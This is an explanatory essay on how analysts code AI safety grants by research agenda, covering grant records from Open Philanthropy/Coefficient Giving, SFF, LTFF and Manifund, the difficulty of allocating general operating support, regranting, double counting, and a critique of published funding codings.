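# Coding AI safety grants by research agenda, and the problem of general operating support

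## What a grant record contains and what it means to code one

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research, work on law and policy, and training people to do both. Outside the AI companies, much of the money for it comes from a handful of philanthropic funders, several of which publish lists of their grants. Each entry in these lists is a grant record. To learn which ideas gained or lost funding, analysts read each record and assign it to one or more categories using stated rules. Social scientists call this coding.

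Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* is an example of the records a coder works with. It lists a grant of $1,866,559 to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Open Philanthropy, which advised it, recommended the grant. The stated purpose is "approximately one year of operational support". According to the description, the money is "for general support" of an organisation that works on "research, field-building, and advocacy".

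Nobody can tell from the record how much of the $1,866,559 went to any particular line of research. The description lists three kinds of work without giving an amount for each, and "research" could mean research on anything. The amount spent on any one line of research could be anywhere from nothing to the full sum.

Another grant to CAIS is easier to code. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,433,000 for a fellowship for philosophers and for prizes at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, so a coder can at least see what the money bought. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000, and a further general-support grant of $4,025,729 followed in 2023. General support made up about 89 per cent of the roughly $12.5 million in these four grants.

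General operating support, which funders also call "general support" or "operating expenses", is money that an organisation may spend on any of its work. A restricted grant is money for a named project or purpose. Under Coefficient Giving's *Public – Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*, a grantee with restricted money left over at the end must ask for an extension or give it back. A coder can link the dollars in a restricted grant to a piece of work, but can link general support only to an organisation.

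### The public lists

Open Philanthropy is by far the largest source of these records. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, as Coefficient Giving (2025) announced, so its older records carry one name and its newer ones the other. By its own count in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", up from $168 million in 2024, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. (Whether its AI policy grants fall under that heading is unclear, which is a small coding problem in its own right.)

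The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded its 2025 round. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists an expected total of $34.92 million for that round. An independent tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), gives a total of $34.33 million, of which about $29 million went to AI.

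Two smaller lists cover grants to individuals and young projects. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) publishes its grants through EA Funds, the group of donor-supported funds it belongs to, and readers have to add up the entries to get a yearly total. Manifund runs a regranting programme, in which chosen individuals each get a budget to give away. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants worth $2.0 million in its "2025" cycle, which runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026.

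The CAIS exit grant is nearly as large as Manifund's whole cycle. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than four times SFF's entire 2025 round. Any chart in dollars therefore mostly reflects how the analyst coded Coefficient Giving's records. The small lists have more influence when the analyst counts grants instead of dollars.

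The lists also differ in their fields:

| List | Fields in a record | Field for topic |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Title, organisation, focus area, amount, date; a short description for most grants up to mid-2025 | Focus area, very broad |
| SFF | Source of the money, organisation, amount, receiving charity, purpose | None |
| LTFF, in the EA Funds database | Fund, project summary, grantee, payout amount | None beyond the fund |
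| Manifund regranting | Date, regrantor, project, amount; sometimes the regrantor's reasons | None |

A coder might look for the missing detail in the grant's description, if it has one. Under the older procedure in Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, communications staff drafted the description, and the grant investigator reviewed and approved it and could then send it to the grantee for review. They were writing for the public and weren't trying to sort grants by research agenda. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* dates these summaries from 2012 to mid-2025, so later grants don't have them. EA Funds had already made a similar change. *EA Funds has a public grants database* says the database replaced longer payout reports, in which fund managers explained their reasoning, because the reports took too much of their time.

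The version of a list that an analyst downloads also affects what they can code. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the downloadable file, has columns for grant, organisation name, focus area, amount and date, but none for description. The CAIS exit grant has "Exit Grant" in its title and "general support" only in its description, so an analyst who searches the DataHub file for "general support" will miss it.

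Amounts and dates also need some care. Each record lists the whole award under the date it was made, so the $2,000,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, over two years appears under one date. Some entries combine several grants, such as the record for Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy group, which covers two grants totalling $580,236. SFF's 2025 round included matching pledges, which Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes as commitments to match outside donations up to a set amount, so a recipient may get less than the amount pledged. Yearly totals from these lists therefore measure money promised in a year, which can be quite different from money spent that year.

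The lists also overlap, so an analyst can't simply add them together. Good Ventures keeps its own database of grants, and the ones that Open Philanthropy recommended appear in both that database and Open Philanthropy's. *EA Grants Database* combines the published data of several funders, which saves a good deal of copying, but it lacks any information missing from the original records.

### Agendas, taxonomies and codebooks

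Analysts usually want to measure how much money goes to each research agenda. A research agenda is a line of work with shared aims or methods, and it may span many organisations. A multi-agenda organisation, such as CAIS, works on several agendas at once.

Five categories come up again and again in codings of AI safety grants, although not all of them are research agendas in this sense:

- Interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained model's behaviour from its internal workings, for instance by finding which parts of a neural network represent which concepts.
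- Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual work on what it means for a system to have goals, reason and make decisions, and on what would make such a system safe.
- Evaluations are tests of what AI models can do or tend to do, including benchmarks. A $70,000 grant to Epoch AI for improvements to FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, is one example in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*.
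- Governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI. The same list has $5,423,018 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative.
- Field-building adds people, training or infrastructure to the field, where research would add results. Coefficient Giving's term for it is "capacity building".

A taxonomy is a set of categories, like the one above, with their definitions. A codebook is the set of written rules a coder uses to choose a category and settle doubtful cases. For example, a grant for a course that trains people to do interpretability research could fit two categories in the taxonomy above. The codebook could have a rule to classify grants by what the money pays for, which makes this one field-building, or by the subject of the course, which makes it interpretability. Either rule works if the coder applies it every time and readers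 can find out which rule was used.

A codebook also has to define what counts as AI safety. Manifund's 2025 cycle includes a pilot experiment on reducing the need for sleep and a project against the culling of male chicks, so treating the whole list as AI safety funding would be a mistake even before any grant is assigned to a category.

Inter-coder agreement is how often independent coders give the same grant the same code, corrected for matches expected by chance. A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy or period to those of another. Analysts need one whenever a funder renames its categories.

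### From codes to dollar totals

Every published figure for "money to interpretability" or "money to governance" comes out of the same small formula:

T_k = Σ_i (w_ik × a_i)

The amount of grant i is a_i, and w_ik is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the coder gives category k for that grant. The category's total, T_k, is the sum of a_i × w_ik over all grants. Each grant's weights add up to 1 across the categories, so every dollar is counted exactly once and the category totals add up to the total amount of the grants in the list.

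The funder provides the amounts, but the coder sets the weights, and there are three common ways to do so. A hypothetical $100,000 grant can illustrate them. It goes to a university group that will develop interpretability tools and use them to test models for dangerous abilities, so it concerns both interpretability and evaluations.

| Method | Weights (interpretability, evaluations) | Interpretability | Evaluations | Sum |
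|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single coding | 1, 0 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Fractional coding | 0.5, 0.5 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Full counting | 1, 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Single coding is quick and easy to check, but the coder has to choose one topic, and the other disappears from the data. If the codebook always breaks ties in the same direction, it consistently undercounts one category. Fractional coding keeps both topics but requires a number that the record rarely supplies. Unless the grantee has published a budget, the coder has little basis for choosing 0.5 over 0.7. An even split is then a convention, and the $50,000 in the table is more precise than anything the coder knows.

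Full counting drops the condition that the weights add up to 1. Its total for interpretability is the amount of money that went to grants that touched interpretability at all. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but adding up the totals for all categories or turning them into shares of all spending is misleading, because a grant with three relevant categories is counted three times. A finer taxonomy makes this worse, because splitting one category into two that both apply to the same grants raises the sum without any new money.

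If the three kinds of work in the CAIS exit grant's description are the categories, single coding puts all $1,866,559 into one of them, an even split gives each $622,186, and full counting credits each with the whole amount, for a total of about $5.6 million. Nothing in the record favours an even split over any other. An allocation rule divides one grant's dollars among categories, and for unrestricted money it has to rest on something outside the record, such as an organisation's budget or its staff.

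### Topic, activity and type of support

So far "category" has covered three different things. A code can identify the topic of the work (interpretability, governance), the type of activity (research, training, advocacy) or the type of support (restricted or general). Each grant has an answer to all three, even when the record leaves some of them out. Four records, coded on each question separately, come out like this:

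| Record | Topic | Activity | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Initiative for Safe AI, $1,647,005 | AI safety, no narrower | Field-building | General |
| Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, about $1,037,061 | AI alignment | Training | Restricted to the programme |
| SeedAI, $1,610,178 | AI testing policy, among others | Policy work | General |
| Student's trip to NeurIPS, $900 | Interpretability | Presenting research | Restricted |

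The three answers are easy to tell apart in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)*. They are harder to tell apart in its *SeedAI — General Support*, which is for general support "including its work on" policy approaches to AI testing and evaluation, so the record names a topic without tying any money to it. The title of a $25,000 entry on Manifund, "PIBBSS - General Programs funding or specific funding", leaves even the type of support open.

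Most taxonomies put all three kinds of answer into one list, such as interpretability, governance, field-building and perhaps "general support". Funders also mix them. Open Philanthropy's focus areas include "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", which is a topic, and "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which is mainly an activity. Open Philanthropy assigns each grant only one focus area, and it put its grants to the London Initiative for Safe AI and the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator under capacity building. An analyst who filters the database for the AI focus area will therefore miss these grants, although both organizations work only on AI safety.

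The mixed list has some advantages. It is short and gives each grant one code. It also suits grants with no topic worth recording, such as one for a shared office that serves people from every agenda, where any split between interpretability and governance would be invented. Coding three questions requires three judgements per record and leaves many blanks.

But in a mixed list, a dollar counted in one category is not counted in any other. Suppose a funder has paid an interpretability group through project grants for years and then, pleased with the results, switches to general support. The researchers carry on with the same work, but if the taxonomy has a "general support" category, the interpretability total falls by the whole amount of the grant.

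## Coding from titles and descriptions, and what to do when they are ambiguous

To code a grant, an analyst reads the title, then the description, then any linked documents, and stops once there is enough information to assign a code. The fixed order saves time. It also guards against bias, because an analyst who reads further only when the first answer looks wrong will unintentionally skew the totals.

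A coder can assign some grants to a research agenda from the title alone. For example, Open Philanthropy put "scalable oversight research" in the title of a $100,000 grant to Princeton University. Scalable oversight is an established agenda for finding ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check.

Other titles are too broad or misleading. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, has a copy of an Open Philanthropy record for a $237,931 grant titled *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the description shows that the project was about AI consciousness and moral patienthood, meaning whether an AI system could matter morally for its own sake. The title of a $175,000 grant to Daniel Dewey refers to AI alignment projects, but the money was for both a website explaining the risks of AI and proposals for experiments. A codebook therefore needs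 a rule that coders never assign a code based only on broad words such as "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "research".

A description can settle the matter in one phrase. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,167,513 to the Safe AI Forum for "its work on AI policy", which belongs under governance. If the description fails too, the coder turns to linked documents, in this order:

- The call for proposals, if the grant came from one. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for AI safety research has a list of research areas, which narrows the options even when the grant's own text is vague.
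- The grantee's own page about the project or the organisation.
- Papers that came out of the grant. A paper is good evidence if its acknowledgements credit the grant, and weak evidence otherwise.
- The grantee's tax filing. American nonprofits report what they spent on their largest programmes, but a programme can include several agendas, and the filing comes out long after the grant.

Even a very good linked document may not show how much money went to each research agenda. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* is a single record of $14,459,002 from April 2022, which followed a call for proposals. The funder sorted the 24 recipients by research direction, including seven under techniques for enhancing human feedback, seven under truthful and honest AI, and two under measuring and forecasting risks, but listed no individual amounts. Splitting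 the total equally would assign about $4.2 million to human feedback, but a professor's lab and an independent researcher are unlikely to have received the same sum.

### What the funder intended and what the grantee did

The grant text shows what the funder meant to pay for, while a linked paper or tax filing shows what the grantee did afterwards.

A grant's stated purpose and its outcomes can differ widely. In July 2022 Marius Hobbhahn received $30,103 for nine months of independent AI safety research alongside a PhD. According to ARM Fund's *Marius Hobbhahn*, he published several papers and later founded Apollo Research, a nonprofit focused on model evaluations and interpretability. Someone coding by outcomes might put the grant under evaluations, although its stated purpose does not mention them.

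Sometimes the funder records how a discretionary grant was used. Open Philanthropy gave $6,000,000 to the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. According to the grant description, Matheny allocated the money to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. A coder can therefore code the grant as governance, but should note that Matheny chose the centre.

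Coding by outcome also introduces a bias. Successful projects usually produce papers that can be used to assign a topic, while failed projects may produce nothing. If one agenda fails more often than the rest, its total will be too low. Anyone studying which ideas funders chose to back should code from the grant text wherever it is clear enough, and turn to outcomes only where it isn't. Someone who wants to know what research was done should use outcomes first and the grant text second, and accept the bias.

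### Five records with a vague topic

Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists a January 2025 grant of $1,557,000 to Timaeus, a research nonprofit. The purpose field mentions only operating expenses, so an analyst working from the title or purpose would code the grant as "general support". Open Philanthropy adds in the description that Timaeus seeks to use singular learning theory to understand how a model's training data and architecture determine the way it generalises. Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies models, including neural networks, in which many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour.

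That identifies the agenda but doesn't make the category obvious. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a funding proposal on Manifund, describes the group's work as "developmental interpretability", which applies the theory to how structure forms inside neural networks. This points to interpretability, but the same proposal gives new kinds of evaluations as the ultimate goal. *Announcing Timaeus*, the group's launch post, describes a programme that runs from pure mathematics to machine-learning experiments, so a coder whose scheme has a "theory" category could justify using it. Interpretability is probably the best choice because the group uses that word for its own work, but another careful coder could disagree.

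A $100,000 grant for Samet Oymak, a professor at the University of Michigan, poses a smaller problem. Open Philanthropy describes his work as "empirical and theoretical research on scalable oversight of AI". An analyst who separates theory from experiments would have to split the grant or choose one category, but an analyst who codes by agenda would use a single code, scalable oversight. The Princeton grant and Open Philanthropy's grant to the University of Wisconsin–Madison are for the same amount and have the same description, so all three should get the same code. An analyst who uses only the five common categories has to put them under "other", even though their topic is clear.

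The right code for the $2,000,000 grant to Mila is "unclear", because Open Philanthropy recommended it for "the institute's research on AI safety" and named no agenda. Mila's earlier grants include the consciousness project and a $50,000 workshop on human-level AI, but neither is a good basis for guessing what a whole institute would do with $2 million.

Open Philanthropy recommended $19,231 to Adam Jermyn for "independent technical research on AI alignment". This description rules out governance and little else, so the only clue to the topic is Jermyn's own record. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) is an interpretability paper. It describes an attempt to build small neural networks in which each neuron corresponds to one recognisable feature of the input, which would make the networks easier to understand. But in early 2023 Jermyn also co-wrote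 a series of posts on conditioning predictive models, which is about getting useful and safe answers from a language model by treating it as a predictor. Unless one of these works credits the grant, a coder who picks interpretability is guessing from Jermyn's record what the grant funded.

The funder's reason for a grant can also change the code. Open Philanthropy recommended $110,000 to Jérémy Scheurer, also for independent research on AI alignment, but described the grant as part of a strategy to grow the field. It placed the grant in its focus area for growing the effective altruism community, while Jermyn's grant is in the focus area for AI risks. A coder who goes by the work would give both grants the same code, but one who goes by the funder's reason would put only Scheurer's under field-building.

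The FAR AI record is also vague, and the grant is larger. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,400,000 to FAR AI, a research nonprofit, for the expenses of "several AI alignment research projects" by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez. Good Ventures lists the same amount and no further detail. An earlier Open Philanthropy grant of $463,693 to the Fund for Alignment Research is a partial clue, since it was for projects Perez led on misalignment in language models. Even if the new projects continue that work, they could be evaluations, interpretability or new training methods. This grant is also "unclear" unless the coder can find out what the projects were.

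They are worth looking for. The FAR AI grant is about 125 times as large as Jermyn's, so an hour spent on it improves the accuracy of a dollar total much more, although the two have equal weight in a count of grants.

### Compute and training

The research topic of a grant for computing power depends on how the computers are used. Good Ventures' *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research* lists $1,443,540 over three years, awarded in March 2022, to create and maintain a cluster for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, which researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence would also use. If the codebook classifies grants by what the money buys, the code is "compute" or "infrastructure". To classify this grant by its users instead, the coder has to learn what both groups work on and how much each used the cluster.

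Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* describes a further $2,587,634 for Steinhardt's lab, awarded in May 2025. The compute is for Steinhardt, his graduate students and other Berkeley affiliates, whose research is "related to AI safety". The two grants total just over $4 million, and neither description specifies a research agenda. The only way to code them without guessing is to record compute as the activity and leave the topic "unclear".

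Grants to training programmes can also be hard to classify. MATS, the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, gives its participants research mentorship, talks and workshops in "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance". Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 to it for research projects during the winter 2024–25 cohort. Most people would call MATS field-building because it trains new researchers, but a rule based on what the money pays for could make this grant research, since it was specifically for research projects. To code the grant by topic, a coder can divide it evenly among the three fields, at $220,000 each, or look up every participant's project and divide the money accordingly.

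The funder's focus area doesn't help to choose between these rules. Open Philanthropy placed two MATS grants totalling $2,641,368 under its focus area for AI risks, and a later grant for the same programme under its capacity-building area. Money for MATS has gone to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, AI Safety Support and MATS Research, so an analyst who searches by recipient could miss much of it.

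The choice of rule for training programmes can easily outweigh everything else in a chart. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists a two-year grant of $23,648,000 from May 2025, about 36 times the grant for the winter cohort. (The site marks this entry as having failed its source check, so a coder should confirm the amount with the funder.)

Some programmes deliberately leave the research topic open. The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, for example, gave its fellows a broad mandate to decide which research was most valuable, so a coder can't determine an agenda from the grant text.

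The seven main records come out like this under three rules:

| Record | Topic, from the grant text alone | Topic, with linked documents | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus, $1,557,000 | Singular learning theory | Interpretability, or theory | Research |
| Samet Oymak, $100,000 | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Research |
| Mila, $2,000,000 | Unclear | Unclear | Research |
| Adam Jermyn, $19,231 | Unclear | Interpretability, or predictive models | Research |
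| FAR AI, $2,400,000 | Unclear | Language-model misalignment, perhaps | Research |
| Hofvarpnir Studios, $1,443,540 | Unclear | Depends on the users' projects | Compute |
| MATS, $660,000 | Alignment, interpretability and governance | Depends on the participants' projects | Training, or research |

### Regranting

When a funder gives money to an intermediary for regranting, the topics are settled only when the intermediary chooses the final recipients. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes such a programme, funded by a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Its grants include one to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley on explaining the decisions of superhuman AI systems, one to Wenbo Guo at Santa Barbara on automated tests of language models, and one to Florian Tramèr at ETH Zurich on robustness to several kinds of attack. Someone who coded the $12 million before FAR.AI chose these recipients would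 not have known the topics. FAR.AI lists the projects without amounts, so someone who codes the final grants knows the topics but can't divide the money among them.

The other difficulty is double counting. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (*July 2021*) reported that the LTFF had received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF. The LTFF's round paid out $982,469 to 18 grantees. An analyst who adds SFF's list to the LTFF's counts the $675,000 when the LTFF receives it and again when the LTFF gives it away. If the LTFF gave it all away in that round, the combined total would be $1,657,469, which is 69 per cent more than the $982,469 that grantees received.

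Pooled funds make the duplicates harder to spot. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, set up the Alignment Project to fund alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the fund's total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI announced its contribution separately as a $7.5 million grant. Because the currencies and amounts differ, a search for identical entries will miss this duplicate. Another contributor, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is itself a fund, so the same money may appear in the original donor's list, that fund's list and the Alignment Project's awards.

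The simplest way to total grants by topic is to count money at the last step the data cover. The analyst leaves out transfers into a fund if the fund's own grants are in the dataset, and otherwise keeps them, coded as regranting with the topic unclear. With this method, money that a donor gave in one year may only show up under an agenda the next year. To study who supplied the money, the analyst has to count it at the first step instead, and the two sets of totals shouldn't share a chart.

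A fund's report can also list grants that the fund didn't pay for. EA Funds' *December 2021* lists $50,000 for John Wentworth's alignment research among the LTFF's highlights, but notes that the LTFF recommended the grant to a private funder. The grant belongs in a total of money that reached researchers, but not in a total of LTFF spending. Separate columns for who paid for a grant and which fund's report listed it make it possible to calculate both totals.

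### A short model codebook

The rules below cover all of these cases, but an analyst would still have to define the categories and what counts as AI safety.

1. Read the title, the description, the call for proposals, the grantee's page, papers that credit the grant, and the tax filing, in that order. Stop at the first that gives a topic in the taxonomy. "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "research" are not topics.
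2. Code the activity separately. Compute and training are activities, and such a grant gets a topic only if the evidence provides one.
3. If several topics remain, prefer the words about what the money is for to the words about the recipient. If that doesn't break the tie, divide the amount evenly. A broad term in the list, such as "AI alignment", takes its share as "unclear".
4. Use "other" when the topic is known but the taxonomy has no category for it. Use "unclear" when the topic is still unknown after every step in rule 1. Never merge the two.
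5. Mark confidence as high if the grant text gives the topic, medium if a linked document does, and low if the code depends on an even split.
6. Copy the words that settled the code, with their source and the date of reading.
7. Leave out transfers to any fund whose own grants are in the dataset.

Two of Mila's grants show why rule 4 matters. In a taxonomy with only the five common categories, the $237,931 grant for research on consciousness is "other" and the $2,000,000 grant for research on AI safety is "unclear". Adding a category for consciousness research would fix the first, but the second would stay "unclear" because its description doesn't name a research agenda.

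Rule 6 matters because funders edit their records. Open Philanthropy, for example, noted that it had updated the amount of a grant to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator in May 2025. A saved copy of the wording lets another coder check the decision even if the page changes or disappears.

General support for organisations with several agendas needs its own allocation rule. Rule 3 would divide the grant evenly among the agendas its description happens to mention, which is a poor way to code a large grant.

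### Does an "unclear" code only hide the problem?

A critic could say that "unclear" amounts to missing data, that hurried coders will overuse it, and that readers will skip it, so the remaining categories will look more reliable than they are. The critic could add that the grants coded this way aren't a random sample. A funder that trusts a grantee has less reason to specify the work, so the money missing from the topic totals may go mostly to established organisations.

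The seven records in the table show how serious this can be. They total $8,179,771. Under the model codebook, with Jermyn's grant as unclear, about $6.08 million of that has no known topic, or 74 per cent. Interpretability gets $1,777,000, made up of the Timaeus grants and a third of the MATS grant. That is 22 per cent of all the money but 85 per cent of the money with a known topic. An analyst who drops the unclear grants and publishes the second figure has in effect assumed that Mila, FAR AI and the rest spend their money in the same proportions as Timaeus, Oymak and MATS. There is no reason to believe that. (These records are here because they are hard to code, so the unclear share in a full list should be lower.)

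The critic is right about charts that leave out the unclear money, but making coders pick a topic for every grant hides more. A $2 million grant for "research on AI safety" would be counted as interpretability or evaluations, and nobody reading the total could tell that a coder had guessed. With an "unclear" code, the analyst can publish a range. If the codes for Timaeus and MATS are right, interpretability received at least $1.78 million from these seven grants, and as much as $7.86 million if all the unclear money went there too. That range is too wide to be much use, but it accurately reflects what can be learned from the records.

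Overuse of the "unclear" code by hurried coders is easier to deal with. Rule 1 requires them to try every kind of evidence before they mark a grant unclear, and a second coder can check a sample of those grants.

A separate code for unclear grants also helps readers see when the records get worse. If the unclear total jumps after mid-2025, when Coefficient Giving's summaries stop, the cause may be the missing summaries rather than a change in what the funder supports.

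## Published codings of AI safety money and what they found

Several analysts have published codings of AI safety money, and their totals differ widely. One put about $19 million of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants under evaluations. Another has only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in that category for the whole period from 2005 to mid-2026. The totals differ mainly because the analysts disagree about what counts as one entry and because the second dataset leaves out most of the funder's grants. Differences in how they read grant descriptions explain little of the gap.

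### Budgets instead of grants

The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, used organisations' budgets in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) to estimate what each organisation spent on AI safety per year, whatever the terms of its funding. It then sorted the spending by field of work. It estimated total spending of $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017.

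In 2014 two institutes did nearly all AI safety work. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford mostly studied macrostrategy, meaning broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) followed a technical agenda of its own. Two years later more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, although MIRI's budget of $1.75 million was still about 27 per cent of the total. Budgets for strategy work grew by only about 20 per cent in 2016, while total spending doubled.

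Many organisations worked only partly on AI safety, so the Centre estimated the relevant share from the mix of their projects. It took each project's topic from a website, or from the grant abstract if the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had funded it. To convert FLI's 2015 round of research grants into yearly spending, the Centre assumed that every grantee spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent of its grant in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later.

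The Centre guessed how many researchers at companies worked on safety and multiplied that number by $300,000, which included overheads and computing. A researcher who leaves a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI might cost ten times as much as before, so measured spending goes up even if the research stays the same. Several researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to companies in this period, so some of the growth in 2016 is just higher pay.

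Counting grants can give a very different total from counting budgets. In March 2017, a month after the estimate came out, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million for general support, nearly three times the Centre's forecast for the entire field. An analyst counting grants would record $30 million for that year. By the Centre's budget method, OpenAI's safety work at the end of 2016 came to at most 1.5 full-time researchers, or $450,000 a year.

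The budget method probably gets closer to the research people were doing. But almost every number in it depends on a judgement, and readers can't check most of those judgements against a public record. The charts and the totals also have different bases, because the Centre had no 2017 budget for the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs rationality training, and added an assumed $1 million to the charts of shares but not to the totals.

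### Open Philanthropy's technical grants, coded by title

In October 2024 an analyst spent a few hours coding the technical AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's public database, relying mostly on grant titles. The analyst coded grants that covered several topics as "Multiple" and grants that fit none of the categories as "Other".

The 2024 grants totalled $28 million, of which 68 per cent, or about $19 million, went to evaluations. Technical grants outside evaluations fell 82.6 per cent, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

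The "Multiple" code avoids double counting, but it leaves any interpretability work inside those grants out of the interpretability total. Coding by title may also favour evaluations. A grant to build a benchmark is likely to have "benchmark" in its title, whereas the title of a general support grant to an organisation that does a lot of interpretability has only the organisation's name.

The projection is a bigger problem. The analyst seems to have scaled up the year to date, since 32 per cent of $28 million is $8.96 million, and extending that from ten months to twelve gives $10.75 million. This works only if the database is up to date, and a member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the database lacked grants the organisation had approved but not yet posted.

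Open Philanthropy's own figure for 2024 was about $50 million. If it covers the same kind of work, the coding missed $22 million. Evaluations would have 82 per cent of the full total if all of the missing money went to them, and 38 per cent if none did. Technical funding outside evaluations would have fallen by between 50 and 86 per cent in two years. The data don't support a figure as exact as 82.6 per cent.

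Every coding of recent grants has incomplete data for its last year, because funders take time to post grants. By October 2024, the funder had had nearly two years to post its 2022 grants but only weeks to post some of its 2024 grants. The analyst could have waited for more of the 2024 grants to be posted, or taken the 2022 figures from an October 2022 copy of the database so that both years had the same posting time.

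Starting from 2022 also makes the drop look steeper, because that was the peak. The single record of $14,459,002 for deep-learning alignment projects dates from April 2022. If the analyst put all of it outside evaluations, it makes up 23 per cent of the $62.1 million. Funders don't issue a call of that size every year, so some fall was likely even if they hadn't changed their minds about which research to support.

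Another reply was about technical field-building. Open Philanthropy files much of this work under capacity building, which the coding left out, so adding the missing grants would raise field-building's share of the total and lower that of evaluations. The missing amount could be large, since Coefficient Giving later counted $168 million in 2024 commitments to technical safety, security and field-building, six times the $28 million in the coding, although that category is broader.

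The remaining disagreement was about whether evaluations are safety work. The analyst doubted that building evaluations leads anyone to act, and thought that very few of the grants were aimed directly at making AI systems safe. The staff member disagreed on both points, arguing that safeguards take work and money, and that people may be more willing to invest in them once evaluations show what a model can do and how fast its abilities are growing.

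No coding can settle that, but it affects which number to quote. The 82.6 per cent figure leaves out evaluations, which makes sense if you see them as a way to measure risk. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of research agendas, takes a similar view, describing evaluations as arguably not safety work in themselves but a useful input. Someone who accepts the staff member's argument should compare the two years with evaluations included.

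The drop also may not reflect a change in Open Philanthropy's views, because a list of grants looks the same whether a funder has lost interest in a topic or has nobody free to assess proposals. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, wrote in reply to a different post that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the programme over the previous year or two, and that the organisation had trouble hiring technical people for the job. When it looked for opportunities it was missing, it also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

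Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* has since applied the 68 per cent figure to a larger total. It puts the organisation's AI safety spending in 2024 at about $50 million, "with 68% going to evaluations/benchmarking". That implies $34 million for evaluations, $15 million more than the analyst found. The percentage came from $28 million of posted grants, and nobody had coded the other $22 million.

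### Starting from the agenda

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* starts with a list of live research agendas rather than with grants. Its authors spent about an hour on each agenda and looked for publicly announced funding from 2023 and 2024. They excluded governance, policy and activism. One aim was to let funders see quickly what others had already funded, although the authors admit that "this proves to be hard".

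Grants were easiest to code by agenda when the agenda was small. Simplex, a group that applies computational mechanics, a branch of physics and mathematics, to interpretability, has $74,000. A project to formalise ideas such as agency has $60,000. Each agenda is more or less one small team, so all of that team's grants can be counted towards it.

The main interpretability agenda is to reverse-engineer models by breaking them into components and working out what each one does. The review lists its funding as "N/A. Millions." and funding for evaluations as "N/A. Tens of millions?" Both agendas are spread over companies, universities and nonprofits, and many of their researchers also work on other projects. The review estimates that each agenda has the equivalent of more than 100 full-time researchers. Even at a low $100,000 a year each, the interpretability researchers would cost over $10 million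 annually, much of it paid by AI companies that publish no grants.

The column therefore gives exact amounts for agendas that coincide with one organisation, but no figures for popular agendas. Counting "N/A" as zero when adding it up would make it look as if donors prefer obscure agendas.

Organisations that work on several agendas pose the same difficulty from the other side, because there is a known amount and no single agenda to attach it to. The review puts them under "Miscellaneous", along with work that is hard to classify:

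| Organisation | Work described in the review | Announced funding, 2023–4 |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | Robustness, much interpretability, other projects | $10,260,827 |
| CAIS | Any type of work that needs doing | $9,800,854 |
| Apollo Research | Evaluations, interpretability, deceptive alignment | $4,885,349 |
| Palisade Research | Security of language models, demonstrations for outreach | $2,831,627 |
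| Apart Research | Research sprints, interpretability, benchmarks | $643,500 |

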